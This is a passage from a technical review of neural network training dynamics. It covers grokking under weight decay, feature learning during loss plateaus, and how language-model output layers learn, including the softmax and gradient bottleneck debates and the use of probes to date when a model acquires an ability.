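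They reach a similar conclusion about double descent in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. A linear probe predicted the clean labels better than the network itself did, so the output layer was not fully using the features. While test accuracy was falling, the probe stopped improving and the critical dimension rose. When test accuracy recovered, the feature kernel had become more aligned with the noisy training labels than with the clean ones. Double descent did not occur without label noise.

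These results show that label noise affects both the features and the output layer. They do not explain why test accuracy recovers, since closer alignment with wrong labels should not by itself improve it. The slow, informative features in the models of Heckel and Yilmaz and of Stephenson and Lee would explain the recovery, but the critical dimension does not measure such features individually.

### Weight decay as the driver of late feature learning

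*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) identifies nonzero residuals as one possible driver of feature change after a network has fitted the training labels. With squared loss and weight decay, these residuals can remain even when the network classifies every training example correctly.

Consider a two-layer ReLU network without biases, and let λ be the strength of weight decay. If the tangent kernel stays constant during the initial fit, the share of the target left unfitted along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ is

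2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

This is the residual of ridge regression with a penalty of 2λ. For λ = 0.05, about 1% of the target remains when Λ = 10, 9% when Λ = 1 and 50% when Λ = 0.1. The remaining share is largest in the directions that the current kernel represents most weakly.

The remaining residual can then strengthen the kernel. Suppose that a residual r along a target direction makes Λ grow at the rate qr, where q is a positive constant, while weight decay shrinks Λ at the rate 2λΛ. If the target's component in this direction is y, substituting the residual above gives

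dΛ/dt = 2λ[qy/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

When λ is small, the speed is approximately proportional to λ. With learning rate η, the delay is therefore about 1/(ηλ) steps, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. Stronger decay also lowers the value that Λ can eventually reach. If the decay is too strong, the network fails to generalise, and if it is stronger still, the network cannot fit its training data.

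Smooth growth in Λ can still produce a sudden rise in test accuracy. An example is classified correctly only when the output for its correct class exceeds the largest wrong one. If many test examples reach that point at similar values of Λ, accuracy jumps.

Pracher and colleagues tested the theory on a ReLU network learning addition modulo 97. Periodic patterns in the network's tangent kernel grew stronger between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was no longer rising for much of that time. Such patterns suit the task because adding a constant moves every number the same distance around a circle of 97 values.

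They also trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, using 84 learning rates η and 90 strengths of weight decay λ. Among the networks that generalised, the time taken to reach 10% test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The same relation held for the time taken to reach 80% accuracy in a set of 1,890 transformers, although the theory does not strictly apply to them.

This relation is weak evidence for feature learning because, as Pracher and colleagues note, linear models with fixed features also show it. They also fitted the constants in their predicted boundary to the observed boundary instead of measuring them from the kernels. The fitted starting strength and generalisation threshold differ by only 0.03%, so these values cannot describe how much the kernel grew.

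An experiment that changed the kernel directly gives better evidence. The researchers trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair sharing the same data and initial weights. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel, averaged by label, towards that of a trained network. The networks with the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

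The head start persisted after the penalty ended, which supports a causal role for the kernel. However, the trained network had learned from a different random half of the number pairs, so its kernel could also pass on information about the task that the student's own training data lacked.

### Better features during a flat loss

Features can also improve while the training loss is flat. One example is silent alignment, which occurs early in training from small weights. Akash Kumar studies much longer plateaus in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, where the network is trained with Muon. Exact Muon steps do not shrink with the gradient, so the weights keep moving during a plateau.

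In these experiments, a ReLU network with a frozen output layer was trained to imitate another network that depended on only a few input directions. For thousands of steps, the loss alternated between two values from one step to the next, but the features still aligned with the relevant directions. In 29 of 33 settings, the least well-learned direction was still improving during the second half of training. In three settings with 16 or more relevant directions, however, at least one direction remained mostly unlearned.

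For six of the clearest cases, Akash Kumar projected the hidden weights onto the directions to which the network was most sensitive, then fitted new output weights. This reduced the training loss by a factor of about 5 to 11, which showed that the learned directions were useful. The projection also changed the features, so the frozen output layer may not account for the whole difference.

Freezing later layers produced a similar plateau in deep residual networks. When only the first layer trained, the loss stayed within 5% of its starting value in almost all runs, while the alignment of the least well-learned direction rose by 0.38 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. In networks eight layers deep, the loss fell by 8–14% when the later layers were allowed to train slowly. Momentum disrupted the effect in these networks, as did Muon's usual approximation of the exact step, so the plateau may not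 occur in ordinary Muon training.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformer language models on tasks such as binary addition and graph search. Linear probes found intermediate results, including the bits carried from one column to the next in addition, before the loss dropped sharply. In models that had mastered 16-bit addition, removing the carry information raised the loss from less than one billionth to 0.031, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

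That test shows that the final models use the carry information, but it does not show that the information's early appearance caused the later drop in loss. Many of the early features became harder to detect after the drop. The models saw each example at most once and did not memorise the training set first, so Naidu and colleagues do not classify the pattern as grokking.

Some aspects of a network can get worse during a loss plateau while others improve. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the attention patterns of small transformers gradually improved before the loss fell, but their hidden representations collapsed and their outputs became repetitive.

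### Which disagreements are about definitions

Much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts of grokking comes from their different uses of the word "lazy". Chou and colleagues describe a lazy phase as one in which the output layer does most of the learning while the features stay nearly fixed. In the main experiment by Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, the output layer is not trained, and "lazy" means only that the tangent kernel is nearly constant.

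Chou and colleagues also test a strict version of the theory, in which features do not improve until test accuracy starts to rise. Their results contradict that version but fit a gradual one, because α changes the speed of feature learning continuously.

The names of the regimes are also confusing. Chou and colleagues call networks with large initial output weights "rich", while Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues call networks with a large output multiplier "lazy", but both groups find that a larger output scale tends to produce grokking. The term "grokking" is also ambiguous. The MNIST example counts as grokking if the term only requires a delayed rise in test accuracy, but not if it also requires features that improve throughout training.

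### Which disagreements are about data

Whether the tangent kernel is nearly constant before grokking seems to depend on the task. Chou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found that the kernel changed substantially before test accuracy rose. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues saw target alignment rise steadily in their polynomial task, while Chou and colleagues saw it do so in some runs and fluctuate in others.

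Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay on addition modulo 23, and the weights grew as the network generalised, so Pracher and colleagues' mechanism cannot explain every case. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay, so decay may speed up a change that can also happen without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still considers the causal role of the weight norm unclear.

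It is not yet known whether the features recover along with test accuracy in double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz attribute the second fall in error to layers that learn slowly, while Chou and colleagues find that noisy labels increasingly dominate the feature kernel. Both studied ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels but measured different things. Tracking linear probes while adjusting each layer's step size would test the two explanations on the same runs.

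## Output layers of language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of V tokens. Its output layer, the unembedding, has one row of weights for each token. Unlike most networks in the earlier sections, a language model has far more outputs than features. Pythia-1B, for example, has 2,048 features and about 50,000 outputs.

### The pull on each row

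Let φ be the hidden state, meaning the last hidden layer's features at one position in the text, and let a_v be the row for token v. The model gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

ℓ_v = a_v·φ

p_v = exp(ℓ_v)/Σᵤ exp(ℓᵤ)

The loss is cross-entropy, −ln p for the token that actually came next. Its residual r_v is 1 − p_v for that token and −p_v for every other token. Under gradient flow, each row moves at the rate

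da_v/dt = r_vφ

and the gradient pushes the hidden state in the direction Σ_v r_v a_v. Each example therefore pulls the target token's row towards the hidden state and pushes every other row away from it, in proportion to the probability that the model gave that token. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, the target's row moves about 50,000 times as far as any other row. The small pushes still add up over many examples, and the rows of many tokens drift in shared directions.

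Output rows also change faster than the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the two matrices in OLMo-1B. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine between a token's current and initial vectors was 0.56 for the output matrix and 0.87 for the input matrix. Some models use one matrix for both input and output. When Lopardo and colleagues trained OLMo-1B this way, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient norm during the first 1,000 steps.

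A model with fewer features than outputs cannot produce every possible set of probability distributions, because its matrix of logits over any set of contexts has rank at most m, the number of features. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

The softmax bottleneck matters less for the most likely tokens. Even with only two features, the rows of the output matrix can lie at different points on a circle. If the hidden state points along one row, increasing its length from zero raises that token's probability from 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, to nearly 1. Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

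### Three sources of a change in a logit

Researchers often date a model's abilities by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and noting when the correct answer first appears. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out that such a date also depends on the output layer, which is still learning. Between two checkpoints, a token's logit changes by

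Δℓ_v = Δφ·a_v + φ·Δa_v + Δφ·Δa_v

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. If the hidden state changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the readout row from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the logit rises from 1 to 3. The third term accounts for the whole increase, because either change alone would leave the logit at 1.

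He et al. use two measurements to separate these sources. A linear probe tests whether information is available in the hidden state. A readout swap takes the hidden state from one checkpoint and computes its logits with the output matrix from another. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher logit than "are". When the final checkpoint's output matrix is applied to the same hidden state, "are" gets the higher logit.

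### An early reorganisation of the readout

To track the readout, He and colleagues approximated each of its rows at every checkpoint as a sum of a few directions from a shared dictionary. Each direction can turn, grow or fade during training but keeps its identity, so they could follow it across checkpoints. They then combined six measures of how much the directions changed.

In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, this combined score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. The peak stood out from controls in which the researchers shifted the six measures in time relative to each other. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked 1–3% of the way through the main training phase, but this peak did not clearly exceed the controls.

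Word categories became recognisable in the rows at about the same time. He and colleagues trained probes on the rows of Pythia-160M to recognise 35 categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from chance level (50%) at the start of training to 87% at the end, and for 33 categories the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. Keeping variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", together in either the training or the test set lowered the final figure to 84% but did not change the timing. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, likewise found that semantic and syntactic structure emerged early, while word frequency continued to shape the embeddings throughout training.

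### Available before expressed

He and colleagues call information "natively expressed" when the model's own readout gives the correct answer a higher logit than one specified alternative. The table compares the readout's accuracy on this test with a probe's accuracy on four tasks. Chance is 50%, and the "best other readout" is the most accurate readout from any other checkpoint except the last.

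| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple verb agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 6.9B, agreement with varied phrases | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |

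In the three agreement tasks, the hidden state distinguishes singular from plural subjects before the model uses the distinction to choose a verb. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of features, stayed near chance on simple agreement. For pronouns, availability and expression rose together, so not every task shows a long lead. In the first two tasks, expression had already risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested, so the exact length of the lead is unknown.

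The fifth column shows that none of the intermediate readouts could express subject number from the step-512 hidden states. If those states had been ready and only the readout had lagged behind, a later readout should have been able to do so. The hidden states probably also had to change before a readout could express subject number from them.

Swapping readouts between checkpoints gives more direct evidence of a lagging readout when the measure is next-token loss. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) when applied to Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states, and by 0.15 nats when applied to its step-512 states. However, these averages mostly reflect other languages, because only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English, the main language of Pythia's training data. For English at step 256, the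 best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73.

Swapping in the final readout can also be misleading. It raised agreement accuracy on Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states from 80% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the original as closely as possible, accuracy was only 57%, so the gain depended on the coordinates in which the final readout's rows were stored.

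### Changing only the readout's learning rate

To test whether it matters how fast the readout learns, He and colleagues trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. All three started from the same weights and trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which dictionary directions peaked | Probe's lead gone by step | Loss at step 128, relative to the middle run | Final loss |
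|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | +0.88 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 0 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | 1,024 | −1.20 | 3.369 |

A faster readout developed earlier and greatly reduced the early loss, but the models finished with almost the same loss. Swapping readouts between checkpoints showed the same pattern. In the run with the slowest readout, the step-512 readout lowered the loss of step-256 hidden states by 0.91 nats, whereas in the run with the fastest readout, each checkpoint's own readout worked best. A fourth run with half the usual learning-rate warm-up had the same median peak step as the middle run.

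These runs show that the readout's learning rate can affect when a model expresses information. They do not completely isolate the readout's role, because its weights also determine the gradient that reaches the hidden layers. The probe predicted how common the next token was, a much simpler property than subject number. He and colleagues trained each model only once. The readout held about 42% of the parameters in their models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

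### The gradient-bottleneck claim

The readout also limits the feedback that the hidden layers receive. If A is the output matrix, with V rows and m columns, the hidden state receives Aᵀr, where r is the vector of V residuals. This multiplication removes any part of r perpendicular to the columns of A. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) report that GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models lose 95–99% of the norm of the error this way, and argue that the loss makes training much less efficient.

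For comparison, if an error is equally likely to point in any direction, then with m = 768 and V = 50,000 the projection keeps about 768/50,000, or 1.5%, of its squared norm. This corresponds to about 12% of its norm.

Godey and Artzi calculate the reported percentages by dividing the norm of the lost part of the error by the norm of the whole error. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so only their squared norms add up to the total.

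| Norm of the lost part | Norm of the surviving part | Squared norm of the surviving part |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31% | 10% |
| 99% | 14% | 2% |
| 99.2% (random direction, m = 768) | 12% | 1.5% |

The surviving norms of 14–31% agree with the cosines, mostly 0.1 to 0.3, that Godey and Artzi measured between the original and projected errors. A loss of 99% is thus close to what the shape of the matrix alone would produce, and it does not mean that only 1% of the norm gets through.

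A better-chosen set of directions could keep more of the error. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of the error over a batch, but the trained output matrix does not align with them.

Losing a large part of the error in the backward pass is not necessarily harmful, however. Moving the hidden state by δ changes the logits by Aδ, so the lost part corresponds to logit changes that the hidden state could not produce while A stays fixed. Aᵀr is still the exact gradient for the hidden state. The full error r also trains the rows of A, which changes which parts of the error can pass back later.

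Suppose there are three tokens, a single feature φ = 1, and output weights of 1 for every token. If the third token is correct, the residuals are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3. They cancel when passed back through the equal weights, so the hidden state receives no gradient. A step of size 0.3 on the output weights changes them to 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2. The hidden state then receives a gradient of about 0.18 from the same example.

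### Evidence from pretraining

Godey and Artzi tested the effect on training with eight models of about 2 billion parameters, each trained on about 11 billion tokens. All had the same six-layer network of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Each model's output matrix was the product of two smaller matrices, which limited its rank. The limits ranged from 32 to 4,096 across the models.

Higher ranks gave consistently lower loss. The model with rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with rank 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training data. The differences were much smaller near full rank. The weighted average score on six benchmarks was 41.4 for rank 32, 48.9 for rank 2,048 and 49.4 for rank 4,096.

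A second experiment used an artificial language, SpamLang, in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen token. A transformer with 576 features found the language harder to learn as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, and at the largest size no learning rate that Godey and Artzi tried worked properly. The transformer can represent the solution for any vocabulary size, so they concluded that the difficulty comes from optimisation. They also tried to reduce the bottleneck without redesigning the output layer, for instance by pushing the output matrix towards orthogonality, but every attempt slowed training.

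### A test that changes only the backward path

A low-rank output matrix restricts both the model's predictions and the gradient passed back to the hidden state. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separates these effects by restricting only the gradient. In the test condition, the model computes its usual logits and the output rows receive their usual updates, but the hidden state receives a gradient computed from a low-rank approximation of the output matrix. Murugan rescaled this gradient to its usual size, tuned the learning rate for each condition and repeated each run with five random seeds.

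The table shows how much each restriction increased the validation loss compared with normal training.

| Model | Rank kept | Restricted gradient only | Low-rank output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Subword tokens, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

The low-rank matrix always did more damage than the restricted gradient, so the 2-billion-parameter experiment cannot measure the effect of the gradient alone. But the restricted gradient was also harmful, with an increase about one third to two thirds as large. That increase is uncertain for the subword model, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero without the seed used to tune the learning rate.

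Both conditions remove some of the m directions that normally reach the hidden state, so neither directly tests the original claim about the natural bottleneck, which concerns the V − m directions that never reach it. Murugan tried several ways of sending the missing part of the error into earlier layers, and none reliably improved on well-tuned ordinary training. In another test, removing that part from the update to the output rows raised the loss by 0.63, so the error that the hidden state does not receive still helps train the output layer.

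Murugan also offers a simpler explanation for the SpamLang failures. Each sequence contains 64 copies of one token, so at the largest vocabulary size the model saw only about five independent sequences per token. In a simplified version with a fixed number of training positions, a small model reached 100% accuracy with 128 independent examples per token, but 27% with two examples per token, each repeated 64 times. In that version, the model had to learn a separate arbitrary answer for each token. On SpamLang, a transformer could instead learn a general copying rule, so the simplified version shows a confound in the original experiment but does not fully explain its result.

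Adding output classes that never occurred in the text had almost no effect on the loss, even when it raised the total from 256 to 4,096 classes. This is weak evidence against the bottleneck, because a model soon gives such classes very low probabilities, so they contribute almost nothing to the error.

The main limitation is scale, since Murugan's largest model had only 2.26 million parameters and trained on 1.23 million tokens. The experiments show that the harm is not established, but they cannot rule it out in models a thousand times larger.

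### A second route for the gradient

A later paper by Godey and Artzi, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), provides some evidence at a larger scale. It adds a second output path that can predict a token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. The gradient from this path passes back through the available positions instead of the whole vocabulary, so it loses much less of its norm, especially early in a text. With this addition, models of up to 1.7 billion parameters reached lower losses, including on tokens they did not copy.

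In a 135-million-parameter model, the extra path lowered the loss by 0.031 nats. Blocking its gradient from reaching the hidden layers reduced the improvement to 0.008 nats. The path did not improve a model that predicted bytes, which had only 257 outputs for 576 features and therefore no bottleneck.

Both results fit the claim, but they also have other explanations. Blocking the gradient prevents the hidden layers from learning features that help the model find the right position to copy, and copying a single byte may be less useful than copying a whole token. Murugan recommends keeping the forward model fixed, which this comparison does not do, and each of the two controls used only one seed.

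### Dating what a model has learned

The date of an output change is the training step at which the hidden state and the readout together first pass a particular test. The information may be available in the hidden state earlier. For simple agreement in Pythia-6.9B, a probe succeeds by step 512, but the model's own readout succeeds only by a later checkpoint. The difference is small compared with the full 143,000 steps, but many studies date abilities to this early period. For example, induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, form roughly 1–2% of the way through training in large models.

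Probes can also date a model's learning of a task too early. On the task of identifying who received an object, a probe was 92% accurate on Pythia-6.9B before the model had been trained, so high accuracy later does not show that the model had learned the task. A probe can also find information that the model does not use. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the probe's accuracy alongside its accuracy at initialisation, the accuracy of the model's own readout, and the results of swapping readouts.

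Different measures of the same ability can disagree even at the end of training. For agreement across a relative clause, a probe on Pythia-6.9B was almost perfect, and the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one 75% of the time. The correct verb was never the most likely next token, but that token could be another word that fits the sentence. Depending on the measure, the ability could appear to emerge early, late or never.

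Comparisons between training methods also depend on when they are made. At step 128, the small model with the fastest readout was 2.08 nats ahead of the one with the slowest, but by the end of training it was only 0.04 nats ahead. Width-scaling rules that give the output layer its own learning rate could similarly change early results, even if they barely affect the final model.
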